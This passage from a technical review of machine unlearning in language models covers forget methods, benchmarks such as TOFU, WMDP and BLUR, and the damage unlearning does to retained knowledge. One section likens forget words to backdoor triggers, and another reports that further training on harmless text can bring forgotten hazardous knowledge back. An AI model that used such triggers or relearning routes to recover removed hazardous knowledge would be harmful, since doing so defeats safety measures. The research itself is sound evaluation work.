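| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The retain loss was 0.45 before unlearning, so the rise with free recall is very large. The forget sets rank in the same order in all three columns, as the first-order account predicts. But there are only three forget sets, and they also differ in wording and format. The order also changes with the measure. In the main gradient-ascent results, the retain answers had a lower probability after unlearning with the RWKU-style set (0.368) than with free recall (0.527). Kim and colleagues' method still did the least damage, at 0.621. The paper gives no cosine for the memorised facts, so it is unclear how much of their advantage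 comes from direction and how much from size.

### When retraining would leave shared patterns alone

A model retrained without the forget set, the standard target of unlearning, can still predict much of the forget text because the retain set teaches many of the same patterns. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that gradient ascent can, in this situation, leave a model further from the retrained one than it was at the start. They attribute this to statistical dependence between the two sets, meaning that examples in one carry information about examples in the other.

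The dependence between forget and retain data is easiest to see when the forget set is drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without the forget set was not trained on those examples, but they are similar to the ones it was trained on, so its accuracy on them should match its accuracy on a test set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the probability of the two accuracies differing by at least ε is at most 2 exp(−2|F|ε²), where |F| is the number of forget examples. With 1,000 forget examples, the probability of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. Pushing accuracy on the forget set well below test accuracy therefore moves the unlearned model away from the retrained model it is supposed to match. The bound assumes that the examples are independent and the forget set is chosen at random, so it does not cover a request to delete everything about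 one person.

They also analyse logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a penalty that keeps its weights small and an exponential loss in place of the usual logarithmic one. In the simplest case the classifier has a single weight w, and every example in both sets pushes that weight up equally. The average loss is then e<sup>−w</sup> on either set. The original model and the retrained model minimise the same expression:

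$$e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. Since both have the same best weight, the right update is no update at all. But descent on the retain set combined with ascent on the forget set minimises:

$$e^{-w} - e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

The two losses cancel, so only the penalty remains and the best weight is zero. With λ = 0.1, the original and retrained weights are both about 1.75, so unlearning erases what the classifier had learned. Halving the forget loss's coefficient gives a weight of 1.33, which is closer to the retrained value but still moves the classifier away from it.

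With many weights, the outcome depends on how common each feature is in the two sets. Here Mavrothalassitis and colleagues assume that the data falls into groups with no features in common, and that every example with a given feature pushes its weight up equally. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples are to be forgotten, or 0.11 forget examples for every retain example. If the ratio of forget to retain examples containing a feature is between about 0.01 and 0.11, the combined method lowers that feature's weight, while retraining would raise it or leave it unchanged. Stopping early cannot help, because every step towards the method's solution leads away from the retrained model. If the ratio is above 0.11, retraining would also lower the weight, so the combined method starts in the right direction but overshoots.

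Language models do not meet these assumptions, but the result suggests why structural and forget-specific tokens need different treatment. A phrase such as "in the genre of" is about as common in TOFU's forget answers as in its retain answers, so retraining without the forget set would hardly change how the model predicts it. A forgotten author's name appears mostly in the forget set, so suppressing it to a limited degree moves the model closer to the retrained one.

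Further training on the retain set does not always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show this with 14 labelled points and a small nonlinear classifier. Four of the points lie in the same place, and two of those four must be forgotten. Retraining on the other 12 points keeps the original boundary and classifies 11 of them correctly. In the combined method, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points in the same place, so none of the four affects the boundary. The method settles on a different boundary, which classifies only 10 of the 12 correctly. That boundary is a local minimum of the retraining loss, so ordinary training on the retain set cannot move away from it. A different balance between the losses would avoid this failure, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that a similar counterexample exists for every balance.

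Their experiments with image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings of gradient ascent, with or without retain steps, either barely changed the model or broke it. On one forget set, though, some runs with retain steps brought the model closer to the retrained ones without breaking it, but forgetting 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as retraining. For ten random examples, some runs of plain ascent also appeared to succeed, but only with a learning rate and stopping point that nobody would know in advance.

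Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover simple models and do not rule out success with more complex models or methods. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) argues that its method escapes their negative result. The method also uses gradients from the forget set, but it calculates some of them at the original model and combines three terms in each update. The paper proves that this method outperforms retraining from scratch for some sizes of forget set. The negative result is therefore a warning about plain ascent, alone or combined with retain steps, and not about every use of forget gradients.

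### From losses to outputs

An unlearned model may give different answers from a retrained model even if their losses on the forget set match. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) tuned six unlearning methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until each had about the same forget loss as a retrained model. Accuracy on the forgotten images still ranged from 90.4% to 97.2%, compared with 94.0% after retraining. Zhao et al. therefore study the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' outputs directly.

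For linear regression with squared error, they derive an exact formula for the gap between the retrained model and one unlearned by gradient difference. With n training examples, a weight ρ on the forget loss and a single forget example, the gap in the output for a retained example is:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{(\rho/n)\,k_{rf}\,e}{1 - (\rho/n)\,k_{ff}}$$

Here e is the retrained model's error on the forget example. The retain cross-leverage k<sub>rf</sub> measures how strongly a change aimed at the forget example also affects the retained one. The forget self-leverage k<sub>ff</sub> measures how distinctive the forget example is, given the retain data. The same formula holds for several examples, with matrices in place of the numbers.

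With invented values of ρ/n = 0.1, e = 1, k<sub>rf</sub> = 2 and k<sub>ff</sub> = 5, the gap is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Doubling the cross-leverage, k<sub>rf</sub>, doubles the gap to 0.8. Raising the self-leverage, k<sub>ff</sub>, from 5 to 8 instead increases the gap to 1.0, because the denominator shrinks to 0.2. A distinctive forget example can therefore do more damage than a typical one with the same link to the retained data. The formula requires the denominator to be positive.

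This formula can predict a change in the model's answers even where the gradient of the retain loss is zero because, unlike the first-order estimate, it does not contain that gradient. Both leverages also account for the curvature of the retain loss, so directions that the retain data constrains tightly count for less than those it constrains weakly.

Outside linear regression, the formula is an approximation. It assumes that the network is nearly linear around the retrained model and that optimisation runs until it settles, but practical runs often stop earlier. Zhao and colleagues tested it with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO on MNIST and on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Predicted and actual gaps had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 on forget examples and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained ones. But these runs started at the retrained model and stayed very close to it, whereas real unlearning starts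 at the original model. When Zhao and colleagues started gradient difference from the original model on MNIST, it settled at a different solution, and the correlation on forget examples was about zero.

Easy and hard forget sets differed more in the retrained model's error on them than in leverage. The estimated cross-leverage was 1.3 times as large for forgetting every example of one digit as for forgetting random digits, but the retrained model's error on the forget set was 4.6 times as large. The gap in retained outputs under gradient difference rose from 0.009 to 0.031. The damage thus depends on how wrong the retrained model is about the forget data, as well as on how closely the forget and retain sets are linked.

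The full formula takes too much computation for a language model. On TOFU, Zhao and colleagues used a rough version based on 5.6 million added parameters to study Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1.2 billion. Before any unlearning, they scored 400 retain questions by their cross-leverage with the forget set. They then compared the scores with the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' losses on each question. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.26 and 0.49 across three methods and two sizes of forget set. Gaps were 1.3 to 3.7 times as large for the highest-scoring quarter of questions as for the lowest. However, the scores did not predict the size of the gaps, and in four of the five comparisons a simpler score, the question's initial loss or the length of its gradient, ranked the questions better.

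## What happens when an ordinary question contains a word from the forget data?

After unlearning, a model may answer an ordinary question correctly but fail when the same question includes a word from the forget set. Most benchmarks miss this failure because they test forget queries, which ask about the material to remove, separately from retain queries, which ask about knowledge the model should keep. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of query in simple ways and found that several methods with good benchmark scores failed.

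### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues first joined pairs of TOFU questions into single prompts. In one prompt, the model had to name an author born in Kazakhstan, whom it was meant to have forgotten, and an author born in Ghana, whom it was meant to remember. A model retrained without the forget set gave no name for the first author and named the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusing over giving the forgotten answers refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a separate classifier to detect forget queries and then corrupts their embeddings, left the prompt unchanged, and the model named both authors.

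Across many such pairs, both methods scored much lower on the retain query when a forget query came with it, usually because the model refused to answer either query. Gradient ascent scored about the same with and without the forget query, but it scored lower than the other two methods on the retain query alone.

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a simple filter is enough to do well on the standard TOFU questions. Their filter replaces the model's output with a refusal whenever a forgotten author's full name appears in the question or the answer. It handled every retain question correctly and missed only one forget question, which used just the author's surname. The filter removes nothing from the model, and it would also block the retain half of a joined question.

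*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) measures this failure by placing a forget query and a retain query in one prompt, in both orders. The result is the average score on the retain queries minus the average score on the forget queries, with negative values counted as 0. A result of 1 means perfect separation. The scores combine word overlap, similarity of meaning and a language model's rating of the answer.

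On the task of forgetting 1% of TOFU's authors, gradient ascent with a retain loss had a separation score of 0.02, and NPO with a retain loss had 0.03. A method that makes the model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible did very well on separate questions, scoring 0.72 for utility and 0.97 for forgetting, but its separation score was only 0.04. The best of the ten methods, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" while protecting its other answers, had a separation score of 0.28.

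Forget words don't cause all of this failure. Methods that train a model to refuse also did badly on the second of two retain queries, even though the prompt contained no forget query. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to training on single questions. They instead train on prompts that mix forget and retain queries, and report that this works with up to eight questions in a prompt.

### The BLUR benchmark

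Hu and colleagues extended the test to four forget sets in a benchmark called BLUR. For Harry Potter, they had a language model write 200 questions about the series and joined each to a question about one of ten other fiction series. For WMDP, they turned multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry into open questions and added questions from seven college subjects. For RWKU, they paired 1,702 questions about famous people with questions about unrelated subjects, such as car brands and sports clubs. For TOFU, they joined 400 questions about forgotten authors to questions about retained ones.

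They scored each answer by comparing it with the original model's answer to the same question asked alone. The score, ROUGE-L recall, is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the original model's answer.

| Forget set and model | Method | Forget query alone | Retain query alone | Retain query in a joined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
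| Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.311 | 0.142 |
| | NPO | 0.280 | 0.302 | 0.151 |
| WMDP, Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.234 | 0.056 |
| | NPO | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.057 |
| RWKU, Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.092 |
| | NPO | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.053 |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.266 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| | NPO | 0.393 | 0.523 | 0.299 |

On datasets other than TOFU, the joined prompt cut the retain score by half or more. Hu and colleagues saw similar falls when they added a loss that keeps the model's outputs on retain text close to those of the original model. SCRUB trains a model to match the original on retain text and depart from it on forget text, and its retain score on Harry Potter fell from 0.256 to 0.104.

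Gradient ascent on TOFU was the exception, as it was for Thaker and colleagues. But its answers to retain queries asked on their own were already poor, so the forget query could do little further damage. Those answers had a perplexity of 163, compared with 1.1 for the original model's own answers. Perplexity here measures how improbable a text is under the original model.

ROUGE-L is a crude measure of correctness. If the reference is "the capital is Paris", the wrong answer "the capital is Rome" scores 0.75 and the right answer "Paris is the capital" scores 0.5. On Harry Potter, gradient ascent scored 0.291 on the forget questions and 0.311 on the retain questions. Either the method was barely selective, or ROUGE-L is too crude to separate forgotten answers from retained ones.

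The table also has no baseline score for the original model on joined prompts. One of Hu and colleagues' examples suggests that this score would be well below 1. The original Zephyr began with a statement about a prime number p when asked only for Euler's theorem in number theory, but with a number that is the product of several primes when the prompt also included a question about norovirus. The two answers share few words, even though the model had not undergone unlearning. Some of the drop in the table's scores therefore probably comes from asking two questions at once.

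The joined questions are also artificial, since few people use one numbered list to ask about a magic mirror in one novel and a bear's kingdom in another. Hu and colleagues call these questions simple concatenations and suggest harder, less separable ones for future work.

### Questions that belong to neither set

A more natural example from Hu and colleagues is "Is Botox (botulinum toxin) an appropriate treatment for migraines?" Botulinum toxin is a possible biological weapon, so the question names something a developer may want the model to forget, but Botox is also an ordinary medicine. The question fits neither the forget set nor the retain set, and no split of the data determines how the model should respond. The retraining standard suggests that the model should still be able to answer, because a model retrained without papers on biological weapons could still learn from medical text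 that doctors use Botox for migraines.

Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Elder Wand and the One Ring show the corrupting influence of power. The models had to forget only Harry Potter. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for hiding knowledge of Harry Potter and for giving correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers scored 5 for hiding, but more than 80% scored below 3 for correct information. With gradient ascent or NPO plus the loss that preserves the original outputs, more than half scored 1, meaning they contained nothing correct about *The Lord of the Rings*.

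A good answer is harder to define here, because a model that knew nothing about Harry Potter could not make the comparison. It could still describe the One Ring, which most of the unlearned models failed to do.

### A forget word among the wrong answers

Thaker and colleagues designed a second test that avoids most of these problems. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in WMDP's forget data. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. In the remaining questions, the right answer was unchanged and the new option was usually easy to rule out.

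The original Zephyr model generally did better on the altered questions. After RMU, accuracy dropped by nearly 30% in college biology and by 28% across MMLU, to about the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge did worse than guessing in every category tested.

Peleg and colleagues found a milder effect with the naturally worded SUITE questions that reuse a forget word in another context. One question was which letter is the first to occur twice in the word "Challenger". The original Llama model correctly answered L. After unlearning the Challenger disaster on the reduced training data, the NPO model answered C and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer".

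Accuracy on these questions fell from 70% to 58% with NPO and to 56% with RMU, while accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by no more than two points, so the damage was specific to questions close to the forget set. But every score on those close questions is an even percentage, which suggests there were only about 50 of them. A 12-point fall would then mean six more wrong answers.

Peleg and colleagues point out that "Challenger" occurred only in the forget part of the reduced data. Training on that data therefore gave the model no examples of the word's harmless uses, which the full data includes.

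### Forget words as accidental triggers

Huu-Tien and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with training data so that a model behaves normally until a chosen trigger word appears. RMU can create such triggers unintentionally. It trains the model to turn forget text into a meaningless representation, and the model can learn to do this whenever one of the text's distinctive words appears, even in a harmless question.

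Their mathematical version treats the reaction as noise. Suppose a forget word shifts the representation of a retain query by a small random vector ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η in each direction. The model's output then changes by approximately:

$$\Delta \approx J^{\top}\varepsilon, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^{\top}J)$$

J measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the representation. When η is larger, the output is less predictable and more likely to be wrong. This suggests that pushing forget text further from its original representation makes the model more fragile. Huu-Tien and colleagues confirmed this for RMU and its variants. As they increased the size of the push, accuracy on MMLU questions with an inserted forget word tended to fall.

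They also tested two-word phrases from the WMDP forget sets. Phrases closest in meaning to their source documents did the most harm, and the least similar did the least. This fits the trigger account, since a phrase typical of a document is a better sign of forget text than one that could occur anywhere.

The assumption of random noise is harder to reconcile with RMU. RMU pushes the representations of all forget text towards one fixed vector, so a trigger word should push a retain query's representation the same way, rather than in random directions that average out to zero. Huu-Tien and colleagues support their assumption with plots in which the shifts look roughly normal and centred near zero. But the plots show only two of the representation's thousands of dimensions, so there could be a consistent shift along another dimension.

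If forgetting works through triggers, the knowledge may still be in the model, and further training might bring it back. Hu and colleagues found signs of this when they trained unlearned models on harmless text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. The models' answers about the forget set became more like the original model's. Harmless text closer to the forget set usually restored more, while meaningless filler text restored little, and for some models nothing.

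### Random Noise Augmentation

Huu-Tien and colleagues propose a defence called Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), which makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances. It leaves the forget loss alone and changes only the target of the retain loss. Each training step on a retain text works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector δ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν in each direction.
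2. Run the retain text through a frozen copy of the original model up to a chosen layer, which is layer 7 in the main experiments.
3. Add δ to the representation at that layer, then run the remaining layers as usual.
4. Train the unlearned model to match the result. With RMU and its variants, the target is the noisy representation. With NPO and other preference methods, it is the output that the frozen model computes from that representation.

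The noise needs no extra pass through the model, so the method adds very little computation. Why it should help is less clear. For RMU, the retain loss is a squared distance, and averaging it over the noise gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\left\|h_\theta - (h_{\text{ref}} + \delta)\right\|^2 = \left\|h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}}\right\|^2 + d\,\nu$$

where d is the number of entries in the representation. The last term does not depend on the model being trained. On average, then, RNA gives RMU exactly the same goal as before, and any benefit has to come from the added randomness of the individual training steps.

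Huu-Tien and colleagues' proof takes a different route. It assumes that the finished model's own representations carry the noise, although nothing adds noise when a user asks a question. Under this assumption, they calculate the probability that the RNA model "rejects" the disturbance from a forget word. Rejection means that the word changes the loss in the opposite direction from its effect on the ordinary unlearned model, or not at all. The probability is approximately:

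$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+r}\right)$$

Here r compares how sensitive the loss is to the representation with and without the forget word. If the forget word and RNA add equally strong noise and r is 1, the formula gives 35%. (The variances in the proof actually lead to √(1 + r²) in place of 1 + r, which lowers this to 30%.)

With either version, the probability never exceeds one half. As RNA's noise grows, it outweighs the effect of the forget word, and the change becomes equally likely to go in either direction. The result therefore cannot guarantee that the model rejects most disturbances, nor does it bound the size of those that remain, so the support for RNA comes from the experiments.

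Huu-Tien and colleagues used Zephyr, with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts as the forget sets and Wikitext as the retain set. Like Thaker and colleagues, they replaced a wrong answer choice in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". They tested three representation methods (RMU, Adaptive RMU and a variant that adds a random vector to the original representation) and six preference methods. Each preference method combines NPO, SimNPO or DPO with one of two retain losses. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer. Both retain losses keep the model's output probabilities close to the original model's. One uses the squared error between their logarithms, and the other uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

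| | Representation methods | Preference methods |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of accuracy | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| Average share of the loss recovered with RNA | 66.3% | 51.7% |
| Range of recovery | 34.2–83.2% | 18.5–91.4% |

The losses are shares of the original model's accuracy, not percentage points. For example, the model unlearned using NPO with KL divergence answered 29.4% of the altered questions correctly, compared with 59.8% for the original model, a loss of about half. RNA raised its accuracy to 48.0%, while accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions hardly changed. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways to prevent overfitting, were less reliable.

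These recovery rates may be somewhat optimistic, because Huu-Tien and colleagues tried many noise levels for each method and reported the best result. RNA did not improve RMU's scores when they replaced "SARS-CoV-2" with phrases typical of the forget documents. RMU scored 52.7% without RNA and 52.1% with it for two-word phrases, and 41.8% without RNA and 41.4% with it for 16-word phrases.

RNA weakens the forgetting as well. When combined with NPO, it raised accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions from 27.9% to 33.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 29.3% to 34.0% in Mistral-7B. Models with RNA also relearned the forgotten material faster, perhaps because the smoothing that protects retain queries makes further training easier. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that RNA gave no reliable protection on news articles from MUSE, where the underlying methods forgot too much or too little.

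### Why the studies disagree about NPO

Hu and colleagues also inserted forget words into MMLU questions, and their results for NPO contradict those of Huu-Tien and colleagues. Both groups used Zephyr and the WMDP forget data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Study | Method | Ordinary MMLU | With a forget word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huu-Tien and colleagues | Original model | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | RMU | 61.0 | 49.7 |
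| | NPO | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| | NPO with KL | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| Huu-Tien and colleagues | RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| | NPO with KL | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| | NPO with squared error | 56.2 | 43.2 |

RMU lost roughly ten points in both studies, but NPO with KL divergence gained two points in one and lost 26 in the other. Hu and colleagues also found gradient ascent and SCRUB robust, and none of the methods they tested lost much on the other three forget sets.

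Hu and colleagues suggest that NPO and gradient ascent make forget words improbable, so the model is less likely to choose an answer that contains one. But in this kind of test the model normally answers with a letter from A to D, so it has to read the word but not produce it. According to the trigger account, reading the word disrupts the model.

The studies used different keywords. Huu-Tien and colleagues inserted a single frequent term in their main test, while Hu and colleagues drew at random from a long list of technical terms, including "Mpro", an enzyme of the coronavirus. A random term may be a weaker trigger than "SARS-CoV-2", but the terms on the list still lowered RMU's score by 11 points. When Huu-Tien and colleagues switched to two-word phrases typical of the forget documents, NPO with KL did even worse (25.2%), while RMU's score fell by only about four points. Keywords could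 explain the disagreement only if Hu and colleagues' list consisted largely of terms that disturb RMU but not NPO.

The retain loss matters. In Huu-Tien and colleagues' tests, NPO kept 43.2% accuracy with squared error but only 29.4% with KL divergence. Yet Hu and colleagues found NPO robust both with KL divergence and with no retain loss, so the type of retain loss cannot be the whole explanation either.

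The NPO models may also have learned to forget in different ways. Huu-Tien and colleagues trained only layers 5 to 7 and chose retain weights that balanced forgetting against general knowledge. Their NPO model with KL scored 27.2% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, close to guessing. Hu and colleagues judged forgetting by written answers, which NPO damaged heavily. Even on retain queries, their NPO model's answers had a perplexity of 101, compared with 1.4 for the original model, although its MMLU score remained normal. Perhaps this model failed at writing answers but had never learned to react to forget words in multiple-choice questions. Running both lists of keywords on both groups' models, with WMDP's multiple-choice questions as a check, would test this idea.

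Even within one study, the ranking of the methods depends on the model. In Llama-3-8B, Huu-Tien and colleagues again found NPO with KL more fragile than RMU: it scored 26.2% on the altered questions, against 34.4% for RMU. In Mistral-7B, NPO did better, scoring 31.4% against RMU's 27.2%.

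## Is the harm done by shared words or by shared meaning?

Inserting "SARS-CoV-2" into an unrelated question can make an unlearned model fail, so a shared word can do harm without a shared subject. The subject seems to matter too, since removing knowledge of law hurt performance on jurisprudence questions far more than on MMLU as a whole. But legal texts share a vocabulary as well as a subject, so this result does not show how much of the damage came from each.

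Later experiments partly separate the effects of shared words and shared meaning. For short factual questions, shared phrasing did more damage than a shared subject. The damage also depended on how the model had stored the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be retained, which can differ between models trained on the same text.

### Four kinds of overlap

| What the texts share | Forget text | Retain text |
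|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The virus spread through the cell culture. | Gossip about prison cell culture spread like a virus. |
| Sentence form | When was J.K. Rowling born? | When was Usain Bolt born? |
| Subject | When was J.K. Rowling born? | Ian McEwan's novels include *Atonement*. |
| Internal features | Bacteria double every twenty minutes. | Compound interest makes savings grow faster and faster. |

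These kinds of overlap often occur together. The two questions about birth dates share three words as well as their form, and texts on one subject usually share some of its vocabulary. Shared internal features are harder to spot because they depend on the model. One model might represent bacteria and savings with the same feature for exponential growth, while another might not. The n-gram score counts shared words and phrases, so it can miss a shared subject or shared features.

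### Sentence form and subject

In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) tested which retained facts are damaged most when a model has to forget a person. They used ten well-known real people and, separately, the TOFU task of forgetting 1% of the authors. For the real people, GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia, and they kept only the questions the model being tested could already answer.

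They then compared three sets of questions about facts the model should keep. Domain neighbours are people in the same profession, such as Ian McEwan for J.K. Rowling. Entity neighbours are people closely connected to the target, such as Daniel Radcliffe, who played Harry Potter. The neighbour's and the target's Wikipedia pages must link to each other. Syntactic neighbours are questions of the same form about someone or something else. The writers in TOFU are fictional and have no known associates, so the TOFU test had no entity neighbours.

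To compare the form of two questions, GPT-4o first replaced names, dates and organisations with placeholders. Chang and Lee then calculated:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the questions with placeholders, and the number of edits is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If we count in words, "When was PERSON born" and "Where was PERSON born" differ by one edit in four words, so their similarity is 0.75. Two questions had to score at least 0.75 to count as having the same form. Questions in the domain and entity sets had to score 0.4 or less against the forget questions.

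Chang and Lee tested gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and training the model to answer "I don't know". They adjusted the training so that every method forgot a similar amount, since a method that forgets less could seem less harmful for that reason alone. Accuracy fell much more on the syntactic neighbours than on the domain or entity neighbours. Using syntactic neighbours as retain data gave the best protection to questions of the same form, and protected the other sets at least as well as using domain or entity neighbours did.

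The result is about phrasing more than grammar. "Which river crosses Paris?" and "Which virus infects cattle?" have the same grammatical structure but share only one word, so they would get a low score. Two questions score highly only if they use mostly the same words in the same order, apart from the names. Most of those words are structural tokens in similar contexts, and the gradient account predicts the most damage for such tokens. The finding also fits Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which sharing an author's name added little damage.

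The design probably understates how much unlearning damages related subjects in ordinary data. Chang and Lee chose domain and entity questions that were worded differently from the forget questions, but natural questions about two novelists would often share both subject and phrasing. The syntactic neighbours also share some meaning, since a question such as "When was PERSON born?" always asks for a date of birth. A template can account for most of the tokens in a short question, whereas long documents, such as the biology papers in WMDP, rarely repeat whole sentence patterns so closely.

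Sentence form also matters after unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* examines how further training on harmless text can bring back forgotten information. Text similar in form to the forgotten text consistently did this, even when its topic was unrelated. The paper attributes the effect to similar representations and gradients, and argues that a shared topic does not fully explain it.

### Facts that share a passage

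A model may have learned two facts from the same sentence even if they share few words. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether this makes it harder to remove one fact and keep the other. They trained models on the same invented facts but varied how the training text presented them.

Their main data set contains 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 invented people. In one version, each fact had its own training text. In another, a single paragraph covered everything about one person and often put several facts in a sentence, as in "Richard Perry, born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot." In a third, the paragraph gave each fact its own sentence. Every version included three paraphrases of each text.

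Wu and colleagues then asked the models to forget 100 facts chosen at random. In a further test on the mixed paragraphs, they asked the models to forget everything about ten people, so that no paragraph contained both forget and retain facts. They used gradient ascent and a method called task vectors, which trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget text and then moves the original parameters the opposite way:

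$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha(\theta_{\text{copy}} - \theta)$$

A larger α gives stronger forgetting. For each method, Wu and colleagues increased the strength step by step and plotted the share of the original retain knowledge that was left against the share of the original forget knowledge that was left. The area under this curve measures how well the method separates the two. If both kinds of knowledge fall at the same rate, the curve is a straight diagonal and the area is 0.5. Perfect separation would give an area of 1.

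The table shows the range of scores across four tests, which combine the two methods with either one or three descriptions of each fact in the forget set. The last column uses an extended version of TOFU, with its own forget sets of 40 question-answer pairs.

| Training text and facts to forget | Llama-2-7B, people | Gemma-2-2B, people | Llama-2-7B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts, scattered facts | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.63–0.65 |
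| Mixed paragraphs, scattered facts | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Mixed paragraphs, everything about some people | 0.55–0.59 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence, scattered facts | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 | – |

Removing single facts from mixed paragraphs was nearly impossible because, in most tests, the model lost the facts it should have kept almost as fast as those it should have forgotten. The exception was gradient ascent on TOFU, which scored 0.58. Removing everything about a person worked better, and so did removing single facts when each had its own sentence.

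The improvement from separate sentences is the clearest evidence that wording matters, because the facts still shared a paragraph and a person. Wu and colleagues also used the same forget text and test sentences for all scattered facts about the invented people, whichever training text the model had learned from. An n-gram comparison of the two would therefore give the same score each time, even though unlearning succeeded to very different degrees. This comparison cannot detect how the model's earlier training had linked the facts.

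Wu and colleagues suggest that facts with intertwined wording are learned together and become hard to separate. They cite earlier work in which a model trained on paraphrased biographies stored many facts about a person in the representation of that person's name. Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. Paragraphs with one fact per sentence resemble the short sentences used for unlearning and testing, so the forget text may affect the stored fact more directly. The test that removed whole people also changed which facts the model had to forget, so its scores are harder to compare with the others.

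A second set of experiments used paraphrases to vary the wording of facts while keeping their meaning. With Gemma and gradient ascent, the separation score was 0.57 when each fact had only one wording in the training data. Using three wordings for each forget fact lowered the score to 0.52, while using three for each retain fact raised it to 0.69. Paraphrasing both kinds of fact gave 0.63. A fact learned in several wordings seems to be harder to remove, whether it is a forget fact or a retain fact.

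### The same text in different models

Wu and colleagues changed the training text, so the wording and the model's internals varied together. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the text fixed and changed only the model. They trained six small language models of 254 million parameters each on the same English Wikipedia articles. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the training tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed a separate test set of closely related subjects, and the rest of Wikipedia was the retain set.

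To separate biology from other knowledge, the researchers used Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a small group of parameters for one subject. The group contained one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block of the network. Biology articles updated only the reserved parameters. Training switched those parameters off for a random 10% of the other articles, so the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated the whole model.

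One model was trained without this procedure. The others were trained with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training steps, or for all of them. Wybitul and colleagues did not delete the reserved parameters afterwards or give the unlearning methods any information about which parameters were reserved.

They measured entanglement by averaging the last layer's representations over each text and scaling the result to length one. This gives one point per text. One of their three measures compares the spread of the points within each set with the distance between the sets:

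$$E = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i \in D_r}\|z_i-\mu_r\|^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j \in D_f}\|z_j-\mu_f\|^2}{\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu_f-\mu\|^2}$$

Here z stands for the points, μ<sub>r</sub> and μ<sub>f</sub> for the centres of the retain and forget sets, and μ for the centre of all the points. Suppose the points lie on a line (ignoring the scaling), with the retain texts at 2 and 4 and the forget texts at 1 and 3. The numerator is then 2 and the denominator is 0.5, so E is 4. Moving the forget texts to −3 and −1 lowers E to 0.16. A low E means the sets are well separated on average, but individual tokens in them may still share features.

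By all three measures, more training with the procedure separated biology further from the rest. The largest change came between 40% and 60%. Although the procedure treated the retain set and the closely related subjects alike, they also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

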